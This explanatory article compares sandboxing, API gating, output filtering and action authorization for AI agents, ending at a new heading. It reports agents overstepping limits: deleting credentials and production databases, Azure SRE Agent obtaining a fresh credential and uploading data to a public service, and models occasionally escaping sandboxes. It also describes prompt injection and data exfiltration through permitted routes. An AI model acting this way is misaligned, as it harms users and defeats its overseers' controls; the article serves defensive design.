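# Action authorization, sandboxing, API gating and output filtering: how four controls on AI systems differ

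## How an AI agent acts, and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can act through tools as well as write text. It can query a database, run a program or send an email, read the result, and continue until it finishes the task. The access that makes an agent useful also lets it delete the wrong file or pay the wrong person, so the people who deploy agents add controls. Sandboxing limits the environment in which the agent's code runs. API gating controls which services the agent can use with its credentials (an API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests a service accepts from other software). Output filtering inspects the model's input and output text. Action authorization decides whether each specific action can run. Any of the four can produce a refusal, and the refusals look much alike from outside, but each control works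 at a different point and uses different information.

### One refund, from request to effect

Suppose a shop has a support agent that can run code, read orders, issue refunds and send email. The agent receives a request to refund order 1182, which cost $80 and arrived broken.

The model at the centre of the agent produces only text, so it cannot make a payment itself. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the actions the model requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer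 or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. After a tool call, the harness runs the function, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

For Claude models a tool call carries an identifier, the name of the tool and an input, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* sets out. The shop's refund might look like this:

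```
{ "id": "call_01", "name": "issue_refund", "input": { "order": 1182, "amount_usd": 80 } }
```

The harness reads the request, finds the function it names, and sends a message to the shop's payment service along with a credential, a secret key or token that identifies the caller. The service checks the credential and returns $80 to the customer's card, which is the first point at which money moves. The harness passes the service's confirmation back to the model as text, and the model writes a reply. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, a proposed specification for agent security software, Errico (2026) describes much the same path in an office setting, from user request through agent reasoning and tool invocation to external effect, and warns that an attacker can interfere at any step.

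Not every action follows this path. The shop's agent can run code, so it can also reach the payment service by writing a script that sends the request directly. The harness then receives a call to a tool with a name like `run_code`, with the refund somewhere inside the argument. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor that sits below the tools, includes this objection to monitors at the tool layer, which "see only the actions an agent declares". The path also differs when the model's provider runs the tool. Anthropic runs web searches and some code on its own servers, and the developer's application usually receives the details after the tool has finished, when a check inside the application is too late to stop the call.

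### Where each control sits

Output filtering, despite its name, screens text entering the model, such as prompts and tool results, as well as the model's replies. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 account of the company's coding agent, describes a probe that scans files, web pages and other tool results before the model reads them. The probe adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. Other filters block the text instead.

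Action authorization happens between the tool call and its execution. The check receives the function's name and arguments, so it can approve or refuse a specific action, such as a refund of a given amount on a given order. Fixed-rule authorization applies a written policy, which always gives the same decision for the same inputs. Intent evaluation relies on a judgement, usually a model's, of whether the action matches what the user asked for. Claude Code's auto mode uses intent evaluation for its riskier actions. Willison (2026) reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that Anthropic was making auto mode the default for new sessions on most plans from 14 August. A careful design of either kind fails closed, meaning it refuses the action when it cannot complete the check. It also writes a decision record containing the action, the rule or reasoning applied, the decision and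 the time.

A sandbox surrounds the process that runs the agent's code. The operating system or a virtual machine limits which files, processes and network addresses the code can reach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this as supervising what an agent is able to do, as opposed to what it does, and gives the example that credentials can't be stolen from a sandbox they never enter. A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers the shell tool that Codex supplies, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. In the shop example, a Python script would run inside the sandbox, but the refund call would go directly from the harness to the payment service.

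API gating happens at the service or at a gateway in front of it. It allows a request based on who is calling and which scopes (named permissions, such as "may issue refunds") the credential carries. Errico separates the caller into the human user, the service account whose key the agent uses, and the particular agent session. A gateway that receives only the service account's key cannot identify which conversation a request came from.

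Each control needs an enforcement point, the place in the software where a decision becomes binding. Telling the model about a limit does not enforce it. Codex's harness describes the sandbox in the prompt, but the sandbox holds whether or not the model follows that description. Anthropic's probe only adds a warning, and a model can still follow the planted instruction despite it.

### What older computer security supplies

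Much of the vocabulary for these controls dates from the 1970s and 1980s, when the threat was a person or program sharing a large computer with others. Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to use one machine. Earlier defences had concentrated on keeping outsiders out, but Anderson's panel assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access. An agent that someone has misled is in a similar position.

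The panel proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the user's programs may do. The monitor had to meet three requirements.

1. It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter the mechanism can defeat it.
2. It must run every time. Any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny.
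3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson then checked a Honeywell system of the day against the list. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. For input and output, however, the program called on the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check did not always run. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times. Similarly, a check on an agent's refund tool does not always run if the agent can reach the payment service by script.

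Agent designers have adopted the reference monitor but disagree about where to put it. *Agenra* (2026) places it at the tool call and provides mathematical proofs for the functions in the monitor's core. Despite these proofs, the monitor cannot enforce a rule that the policy's writer left out, and if a compromised directory supplies the wrong address, the monitor will correctly apply its rule to that address. *AgentBouncer* (2026) places the monitor lower, at system calls, which are the requests a running program makes to the operating system. There it can block one harmful step inside a tool's execution and let the rest proceed. But it uses a language model to judge requests that its preset profile does not cover, and nobody can analyse and test a language model as completely as Anderson wanted.

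Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), drew eight design principles from experience. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. They were wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the system must then update the stored result when someone's authority changes. *AgentBouncer* also reuses earlier results, storing its model's decisions for the rest of a run. Fail-safe defaults means that the system denies access by default and lists what to permit. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through unnoticed.

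Their glossary defines "authorize" as granting someone access to certain information. This is a standing permission, which is what a scope still expresses. In action authorization, the word means deciding whether a party that already has access may take a single action.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates why standing permission might not be enough, using a story it describes as nearly true. Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers, had a compiler, the program that translates users' code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the company had given it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to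 write to that directory.

Every check worked as designed. The compiler had authority from both its user and Tymshare, and had no way to indicate which it was using when it opened a file. A confused deputy is a program tricked in this way into misusing authority it legitimately holds. Hardy favoured capabilities as the remedy. A capability is a token that identifies a file and carries the right to use it, so the user could have directed the output only to files the user already had the right to write.

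The shop gives its agent the power to refund, but the text that steers the agent comes from customers, order notes and web pages. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it has no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

### Injection, overreach and error

Prompt injection exploits that weakness. An attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, hoping to redirect it. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the applicant for an interview. For the shop, the hidden text might be a line in a customer's email.

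An overeager action needs no attacker. The agent takes a step in good faith towards the user's goal, and the step goes beyond what the user authorized. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked for a clean-up of old branches (parallel versions of a code project). The agent set about deleting branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local ones. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give a formal definition. If A is the set of actions that the prompt authorizes, explicitly or implicitly, an operation *op* is overeager when

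*op* ∉ A, and either *op* changes something in the environment or *op* reads from a list of sensitive locations.

The hard part is determining A, since users rarely write down what is off limits. In one of the study's scenarios, the user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder that holds some junk, some project files and the only copy of a set of production credentials. Three of the four coding agents deleted the credentials. In paired scenarios, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of cases when the prompt lacked a paragraph spelling out the permitted scope, and in none when the paragraph was included. Over about 7,500 runs, the rate for OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, was 0.2–4.5%, depending on the model. For the three more permissive products it was 5.4–27.7%. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up that generates its scenarios adaptively, found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of benign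 tasks. Both projects set out to tempt the agents, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. Qu and colleagues cite two real incidents, a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025 and a Cursor agent that erased the production database of a company called PocketOS, including its backup, in 2026.

An honest mistake is an error about the facts, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy or someone else's branch for the agent's own. Mistakes and overreach are hard to tell apart from outside. The formal definition makes no reference to motive, so it also covers an agent that deletes the wrong file by mistake. Anthropic lists one further cause, a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own, but wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice. Whatever the cause, Anthropic's defence is to block the action.

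### Six ways the refund could go wrong

Back in the shop, the agent has its request to refund $80 on order 1182. Instead of doing that and nothing more, it might do any of the following:

- **A.** A script it has written reads a key file outside its working folder.
- **B.** It calls the payroll API.
- **C.** Its reply contains another customer's card number.
- **D.** It refunds $800.
- **E.** It issues ten $80 refunds to one account.
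- **F.** It refunds order 1182 correctly and then also refunds order 1183, which nobody mentioned.

The same act can have different causes. The agent might refund $800 because it misplaced a decimal point, or because the customer's email contained an instruction to do so. It might refund order 1183 because that order went out in the same damaged parcel and a second refund seemed helpful. In D, E and F, the agent uses the refund tool the shop gave it, and its permission to use that tool is as valid as the compiler's permission to write in Tymshare's directory.

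## The case for limiting the environment

The case for sandboxing rests on the fact that a script can't leak a key file it can't open, whether the script came from a careless agent or from one that an attacker has misled. Its proponents prefer to decide beforehand what an agent's code can reach, because they don't expect any prompt, filter or better model to make the agent behave safely every time.

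Anthropic supports this view with figures from its own products. In one benchmark, prompt injection attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but around 5–6% when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code harmful instructions, and Claude sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, a defence that compares the agent's behaviour with the user's wishes would not have detected the attack, but limits on file access and network traffic would have blocked the theft.

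Microsoft's engineers reached a similar position, that the "environment is the policy", after failures that involved no attacker. *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026) lists the failures that made the team redesign Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. When the agent's GitHub credential expired during a test, it read the source code of its own harness, worked out the login procedure and got a researcher to complete it, which gave the agent a new credential. Another time it had to interpret a screenshot and had no tool for that, so it uploaded the image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. Both were sensible steps towards the goal, and nothing in the environment prevented them.

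An agent is useful because it chooses its own steps toward a goal, but this also makes it hard to guarantee what it will decide. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, who works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, therefore puts the guarantee in a deterministic layer outside the agent that limits which tools it can call and what it can do with them. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all sell agents or the platforms that run them, so none is neutral, though Anthropic and Microsoft have also published their own failures in some detail.

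### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. Total isolation, in which the program calls no other program, would be enough, but Lampson judged it "quite impractical", since even an innocent-looking request to the operating system can carry information out. He proposed the weaker rule that any program a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it.

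Lampson also identified three ways a program can leak data. It can leave the data in storage for another program to read later. It can encode the data in a legitimate channel, such as the charges on the bill that the owner receives for the job. Or it can use a covert channel, which was never meant for communication, such as how busy the program keeps the machine. Modern sandboxes follow Lampson's rule about called programs almost exactly. The leaks that Anthropic describes came through legitimate channels.

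### How the boundary works

When an agent issues a command, the harness runs it under restrictions that the operating system enforces. On macOS, the harness usually does this with Seatbelt, supplying a profile of permitted and forbidden operations that the system applies while the command runs. On Linux, bubblewrap starts the command inside namespaces, which are private views of the machine with their own file tree, process list and network. A filter called seccomp can also block particular system calls.

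The restrictions pass to every process the command starts. This matters because one command from an agent, such as installing a package, can launch dozens of other programs that neither the model nor the user named. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives this as the main reason to apply restrictions at the operating system level. A check inside the agent's application can examine the command before it runs, but can't monitor what a subprocess does afterwards. Attackers exploit this gap by using a permitted tool to reach a restricted one.

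With Seatbelt and bubblewrap, the agent's code still runs on the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let the code escape. gVisor reduces that exposure by placing a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the code and the host's kernel. A virtual machine goes further by running its own complete kernel on simulated hardware. NVIDIA prefers full virtualization to gVisor, and gVisor to a shared kernel.

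Anthropic uses all three kinds of sandbox. On claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on the company's servers, which many customers share. Claude Code runs on a developer's machine under Seatbelt or bubblewrap. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, uses a virtual machine because its users can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe. Microsoft gives each Azure agent a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly.

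Stronger isolation generally takes longer to start. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gives rough startup times of 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap, 100 for the Firecracker microVM, 200 for gVisor and 300 for a Docker container that runs without administrator rights. The paper's own tool takes about 6 milliseconds, but it shares the host's kernel, and the paper still recommends a microVM where hostile customers share a machine. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so a developer notices a delay of several hundred milliseconds on each. NVIDIA argues that the model's own response time is often much longer.

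Most agents need some network access, so limiting it takes a different mechanism. Anthropic's current documentation for Claude Code describes the usual arrangement. On Linux, the command runs in a namespace with no network connection. It can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program that runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox. The proxy checks the name of each requested host against a list and refuses any that aren't on it, and a program can't bypass this check by ignoring the proxy. The proxy also refuses most listed names that point back to the user's own machine.

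The last step is to keep credentials out of the environment. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that when Claude Code runs in the company's cloud, the sandbox holds only a limited credential for a proxy to Git, the system that stores versions of code. The proxy checks that the agent is sending its changes to the configured branch, and only then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. In OpenAI's cloud version of Codex, setup scripts can use secrets, but the system removes the secrets before the agent starts.

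Microsoft has the most elaborate version. Ordinary tools in the microVM ask for a credential as they always did, and receive a meaningless handle in its place. The proxy at the boundary exchanges the handle for a real credential only if four conditions hold:

1. The request belongs to the tool call that asked for the handle.
2. It goes to the destination authorized for that call, down to the individual code repository.
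3. It performs the approved operation, such as updating one branch.
4. Nobody has used the handle before.

Stealing a handle is therefore pointless, but secrets also appear in ordinary data. Azure SRE Agent once found a customer's credential in a code repository, repeated it in its report, and stored a copy in its long-term memory with a note to leave it alone. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such values before they reach the model, a form of output filtering in the broad sense.

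File limits and network limits depend on each other. With unrestricted network access, a hijacked agent can send out any file it can read. With unrestricted file access, it can gain network access by altering a program or startup script that later runs outside the sandbox. Claude Code's defaults rely more on network limits. Sandboxed commands can write only to the working folder and a few others, but they can read almost the whole computer, including credential files the user hasn't protected.

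### Three modes, and a profile for the shop

Three Codex settings show how much the boundary can vary within one product. The table is based on OpenAI's *Sandbox* and *Agent approvals & security*, and covers the case where the agent can ask the user for approval.

| Mode | Files | Commands | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read-only` | Reads freely; asks before editing | Asks first | Asks first |
| `workspace-write` | Reads freely; edits inside the workspace; asks before editing elsewhere | Runs routine local commands | Off by default; asks first |
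| `danger-full-access` | No sandbox limits | No sandbox limits | No sandbox limits |

Approval is a separate setting. With approval turned off, Codex can only read in `read-only` mode, but in `danger-full-access` mode it runs with neither a sandbox nor approval. Requests to cross the sandbox boundary normally go to the user, but a model can review them instead. Even in `workspace-write` mode, Codex can't change certain folders inside the workspace, including the one that holds its own configuration. NVIDIA explains that such folders need protection because agents' configuration files can contain commands that run later, often outside the sandbox.

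OpenAI is replacing the modes with permission profiles, which list paths and hosts one by one. OpenAI's *Permissions* sets out the format, which is still in beta. Here is a profile in that format for the scripts that the shop's support agent writes:

```toml
default_permissions = "support-agent"

[permissions.support-agent.workspace_roots]
"/srv/support/work" = true

[permissions.support-agent.filesystem]
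":minimal" = "read"              # what common programs need to run

[permissions.support-agent.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "write"
"refund-policy" = "read"         # scripts can read it, not rewrite it

[permissions.support-agent.network]
enabled = true

[permissions.support-agent.network.domains]
"orders.shop.example" = "allow"  # no other host
```

A script that tries to read a key file elsewhere on the machine or call the payroll API fails, because the sandbox profile lists neither. The profile also leaves out the payment service. The harness makes refund calls from outside the sandbox, so the scripts don't need that connection, and without it they can't bypass the refund tool.

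### What the 84% figure measures

The boundary also makes the agent more convenient to use. Claude Code originally asked the user before almost every command and edit, and users approved about 93% of the requests. Anthropic found that people paid less attention as they received more requests. Inside a sandbox, the agent can run commands without asking. *Beyond permission prompts* reports that this cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

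The 84% figure counts interruptions, not attacks stopped or mistakes contained, and it comes from Anthropic's own staff, who are not typical users. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland) reports a smaller effect at Cursor, another maker of coding tools, where sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two figures don't show which sandbox is better, because neither article gives the number of sessions or the mix of tasks, and the two products ask for approval under different rules.

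Fewer approval prompts may well make people safer, because someone who sees six requests a day can read each one. The benefit depends on the sandbox being tight enough that the commands nobody reviews are harmless, which critics of sandboxing doubt.

### Leaks along permitted routes

A sandbox permits everything inside its boundary. An agent needs connections across that boundary to be of much use, but each connection is also a way out of the sandbox.

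Anthropic's account of Claude Cowork contains the clearest example. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could lead Claude to send other files from that folder to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. Cowork needs that service to work, so it was on the list of permitted destinations and the proxy let the files through. In Anthropic's words, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The company had thought of the list as a set of safe destinations, but now treats each entry as a grant of every function the destination offers, including those nobody considered when adding it. Wang and Zheng likewise call control by network address "necessary but not sufficient".

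Some actions happen outside the sandbox, so it can't limit them. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), sandboxing is "only effective if all relevant effects are mediated". In Claude Code, the sandbox covers shell commands. The built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it, under separate permission rules, and so do local servers that supply extra tools. In the shop, a script could gather customers' addresses from the order service, which the profile permits, and return them to the model. The agent could then put them in an email, because the email tool runs from the harness and the scripts' network limits don't apply to it.

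Confinement also does not stop a program from taking the wrong action within its permitted environment. Lampson wrote in 1973 that a program could harm its customer by leaking data or by failing to do what it promised, and that he knew of no general technical remedy for the second except certifying the program. More recently, Azure SRE Agent was instructed to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine and releasing its resources. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent recalled a similar situation in which shutting down had been safe, and went ahead. Restricting paths and hosts would not have caught this error, because the agent stole no credential and contacted no forbidden address. Nor would it catch a similar error, such as an $800 refund on an $80 order.

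The boundary can also be weaker than its advocates suggest. Anthropic says its models have occasionally escaped a sandbox to complete a task, with no harmful intent. Three of the flaws researchers reported in Claude Code let a project's own files run code before the user had agreed to trust the project. In both the Cowork leak and these flaws, the weak point was software Anthropic had written itself. The established components (gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine software) did not fail.

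### Narrower boundaries and one exit

Advocates of containment accept most of this but answer that the boundary was too loose. Anthropic's repair for Cowork, for example, added a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the token issued to that session. Files can no longer go to a stranger's account, although the service is still on the list of allowed destinations. The repair uses a check based on who is calling, an approach taken from API gating.

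*Sandlock* can also limit web requests by method and path, so that a script can read from a service without posting to it. For encrypted traffic, the proxy must first decrypt each request, and the sandboxed program must be set up to accept that. Wang and Zheng also give each stage of a task its own limits. They observe that an agent is most dangerous when it has private data, untrusted text and a way to send messages all at once. A legitimate step often needs all three, so a single sandbox can't keep them apart. The developer has to split the work into stages with different limits. In the shop, one stage could read the customer's email with no network access and pass on an order number, and the next could look up the order without seeing the email.

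Wang and Zheng acknowledge that a hijacked first stage could still pass on the wrong order number, because their tool controls what each stage can do but not what it hands to the next. The developer also has to divide the task into stages correctly.

Brooker proposes running the agent in an environment that can send network traffic only to a gateway, which holds the tools and the rules for using them. In his example, the rules allow only one refund per order, and it can't exceed the purchase price. The shop then knows the most it can lose on any order, whatever text the agent has read. The gateway blocks the $800 refund but still allows a refund within those limits on order 1183, which nobody mentioned.

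The rule itself is fixed-rule authorization, and a shop could apply it without a sandbox. The sandbox ensures that every refund request reaches the rule, as Anderson required of a reference monitor. Microsoft recently found and closed a gap of this kind, which let an agent reach a blocked action through a different execution channel. I think this is the strongest part of the case for containment, because even people who rely on another control need the environment to send actions to it.

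Short-lived environments limit how long a mistake can last. Claude.ai discards the agent's files after each session. In Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft starts a new process for every tool call and ends that process and everything it launched when the call finishes. NVIDIA recommends short-lived sandboxes because old ones collect passwords, private code and downloaded programs that a later intruder could use. Discarding the environment does not undo effects outside it, such as a payment.

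### The cost of upkeep

A sandbox needs continuing work, and much of that work is deciding where to loosen it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists many things that break. Docker doesn't run inside the sandbox. Most database programs can't connect, even to a permitted host, because they don't use the proxy. Some common command-line tools fail on macOS when verifying an encrypted connection. The documentation often suggests excluding the command from the sandbox, after which it runs with the user's full access. If the excluded command runs a script in the working folder, the agent can rewrite that script first and so run its own code outside the sandbox.

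A sandbox's default settings matter as much as its design. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and if it can't start, for instance because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it instead of failing closed. Administrators can change both defaults. Microsoft's engineers describe a boundary that denies outgoing traffic by default, but Microsoft's customer documentation, as of June 2026, listed unrestricted network access as the default mode and described it as suitable for short-lived test environments without sensitive data.

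Sandboxes also take work to build. Cursor spent three months bringing its sandbox to macOS, Linux and Windows, and needed a different design for each. On macOS it relies on Seatbelt, which has been deprecated since 2016, because the alternatives were slower or wouldn't run the right programs. Betts and colleagues found that agents kept retrying commands the sandbox had blocked, so Cursor had to rewrite its tool descriptions and error messages to help the model identify which limit it had hit.

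Stronger isolation can make a product less reliable and harder to monitor. Anthropic first ran Cowork's entire agent inside the virtual machine, and any failure at start-up made the product unusable. It then moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Corporate security teams complained that their monitoring software couldn't see into the virtual machine, and so far Anthropic has responded by letting administrators retrieve logs afterwards. Willison has also complained that sandbox products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard for buyers to know how far to trust them.

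## The case for controlling access at the API

A sandbox can keep the shop's scripts away from the payment service, but the refund tool has to reach it. People who favour API gating want the payment service itself to restrict what an agent may do there. They see the agent as one more client, which the service can restrict in the same way it already restricts a cashier or the nightly accounting program.

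Auth0, which sells login and permission software, makes a typical case for this view in *Access Control in the Era of AI Agents*. It recommends giving each agent its own credentials, starting each session with read-only access, and adding permissions only through a step that leaves an audit record. An attacker who hijacks the agent still can't perform operations outside the agent's permissions.

The check also applies however a request reaches the service. An agent that skips its refund tool and contacts the payment service from a script still needs a credential that the service accepts. And it covers agents that the service's owner doesn't run. A bank can't put its customers' agents in a sandbox, and it has no reason to rely on the harness a customer has chosen. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the servers distrust the agent even when the user trusts it.

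API gating can also mean that the company offering a powerful model decides which customers may use it. Through Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, OpenAI gives people and companies that verify their identity fuller use of its models for security work. This kind of gating doesn't limit what an approved customer's agent then does with a shop's payment service.

### How the agent gets its token

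Many web services control access through OAuth, a standard that lets one program use part of a person's account at another service without the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes how a program can get limited access on someone's behalf, after that person approves, or get access on its own behalf.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to tools, builds its authorization rules on OAuth. Developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The current version dates from 28 July 2026, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next.

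Suppose the shop's payment service offers its refund tool through an MCP server, and Dana, who runs the support desk, is connecting the agent to it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the procedure, which in outline goes as follows:

1. The harness sends a request without a token. The server refuses it, and its reply lists the scopes the request needs and directs the harness to the authorization server, the system that issues tokens.
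2. The harness opens the authorization server's page in Dana's browser and specifies which service the token is for. Dana logs in and agrees to let the agent issue refunds.
3. The authorization server returns a code through the browser, and the harness exchanges the code for an access token. The harness must also supply a secret it created at the start of the login, so a thief who has only the code can't use it.
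4. The harness attaches the token to every request it sends to the payment service.

The token is often a short signed document. Decoded, the support agent's token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "sub": "dana@shop.example",
  "client_id": "support-agent",
  "aud": "https://payments.shop.example/mcp",
  "scope": "refunds:write",
  "iat": 1796461200,
  "exp": 1796462100
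}
```

The first line identifies the authorization server that issued the token. `sub` is the person whose authority the agent is using, and `client_id` is the program using it. `aud`, the audience, is the one service that should accept the token. The last two lines are the issue and expiry times in seconds, fifteen minutes apart. The token contains no order number, amount or customer.

The payment service, or a gateway in front of it, then checks each request before acting on it.

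| Check | What the gateway examines | A request it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry | Whether the authorization server signed the token, and whether it is still valid | One with a forged or expired token |
| Audience | Whether the token is for this service | One with a token for the order service |
| Scope | Whether the token carries the permission this request needs | A change to the shop's bank details |
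| Rate | How many requests this client has sent recently | The hundredth refund in a minute |
| Message format | Whether the fields are present and of the right type | A refund with no order number |

If the agent calls the payroll API with this token, the request fails because the token has the wrong audience and scope. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject any token issued for another service and forbids it to pass the client's token to a third system. The payment service therefore needs a separate token to contact the card processor.

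MCP's authorization rules don't set rate limits or check the content of refund requests, so the operator has to add both. Auth0 recommends a rate limit and a cost budget for each agent identity.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also leaves some gaps. Authorization is optional, and a tool server that runs as a local process and exchanges messages directly with the harness should take its credentials from its environment instead of following this procedure. When a token lacks a scope, the harness can ask for a new token, and under MCP it should request the old scopes together with the new ones. This keeps the agent from losing permissions it needs for other work, but the agent's access grows each time the user agrees.

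Repeated requests for consent also annoy people. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) describes an extension that lets an organization grant access to its MCP servers centrally, so employees can use them from their first login. Anthropic and Microsoft are among the companies adopting it. An administrator can apply one policy to everybody, but makes the decision long before anyone knows what a particular agent will do with the access.

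### What a valid token leaves open

Now suppose a customer's email misleads the agent into refunding $800 on order 1182, making the agent a confused deputy. The gateway lets the refund through because the token has a valid signature and the right audience and scope, the request rate is ordinary, and the number is well-formed.

Sharma and colleagues explain the problem by distinguishing an operator from an operation. An operator is a tool, such as "transfer", and an operation is the tool with its arguments, such as a transfer of $100 to Bob. An OAuth scope grants access to the operator. The bank can ask the user whether the agent may make transfers, but a yes doesn't limit the agent to one transfer of $100 to Bob. Verna and Valfrè (2026) make the same point about email in *Beyond the Sandbox*, writing that a valid `send_email` scope allows "sending anything to anyone".

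A narrower scope, such as "refunds up to $100", would stop the $800 refund but not an unrequested $80 refund on order 1183. Sharma and colleagues argue that narrower scopes can't solve the problem in general, because every combination of amount and recipient would need its own scope, and some amounts aren't known when the user gives consent. Their example is a user who asks an agent to pay "a quarter of my Citi balance", which nobody can calculate until the agent has looked up the balance.

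A spending cap also serves a different purpose from permission for one task. If a company limits its agents to $500 per transaction and a user asks for a $100 payment, the cap doesn't entitle the agent to pay $499. The same researchers simulated calls that kept the tool but changed the amount or the recipient, and every one passed a scope check. This result follows from the definition of a scope, so the simulation illustrates the gap but doesn't measure how often agents make such calls.

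Ten refunds of $80 to one account are harder still to catch, because each is acceptable on its own. A rate limit counts requests, and ten refunds in an afternoon may be a normal number. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and identified two main remaining gaps: limits on the combined effect of several permitted actions, and enforcement at the moment the agent acts.

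The gap is wider when the actions involve several services. Verna and Valfrè, whose company sells a check that surrounds the agent, point out that each tool server receives only its own calls. If the shop's agent takes addresses from the order service and emails them out, its scopes allow both requests, and neither service has a record of the other's request.

### Whose authority is in use

Agents also pass work to other agents. If the support agent hands refunds to a specialist refund agent, that agent needs a token too. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a way to get one. A program presents a token it holds to the authorization server and requests a new one, which can have a narrower scope or a different audience.

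The new token can take either of two forms. With impersonation, the payment service can't distinguish the agent from Dana. With delegation, the token identifies both Dana and the agent acting for her, and it can include earlier agents as well:

```json
{
  "sub": "dana@shop.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "refund-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the current actor, and the one nested inside it identifies the agent that passed on the work. Under the standard, the service must base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only". In the shop, the support agent is the one that reads customers' emails, so it is the easiest to mislead. If it passes a bad request to the refund agent, the payment service can see the support agent's name in the token but is not allowed to refuse the request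 for that reason.

The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If Dana withdraws the support agent's access, a token the refund agent already holds may keep working until it expires, unless the shop has built a way to cancel it.

Real systems are less orderly than the standard. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft standard, was written because different kinds of token represent the acting party inconsistently. Another draft, *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), sets out how one kind of token should carry the identities of both the agent and the person or system it acts for. MCP is further behind. In *The New MCP Roadmap*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) concede that its authorization assumes a person will approve access in a browser, while more and more callers are agents that delegate to sub-agents or work for a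 user who isn't present. They list agent identity and delegation among the work still to do.

Researchers have proposed stricter ways to track delegated authority. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) arranges scopes in a tree and lets an agent use a resource only if the agent's active session falls within the resource's scope or a scope above it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes VERA, a system that records delegations as a network. An agent shared by several people keeps its access after someone revokes one delegation, as long as another valid route leads to it. Such schemes establish who passed authority to whom, but not whether anybody wanted a refund on order 1183.

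### Putting the refund into the permission

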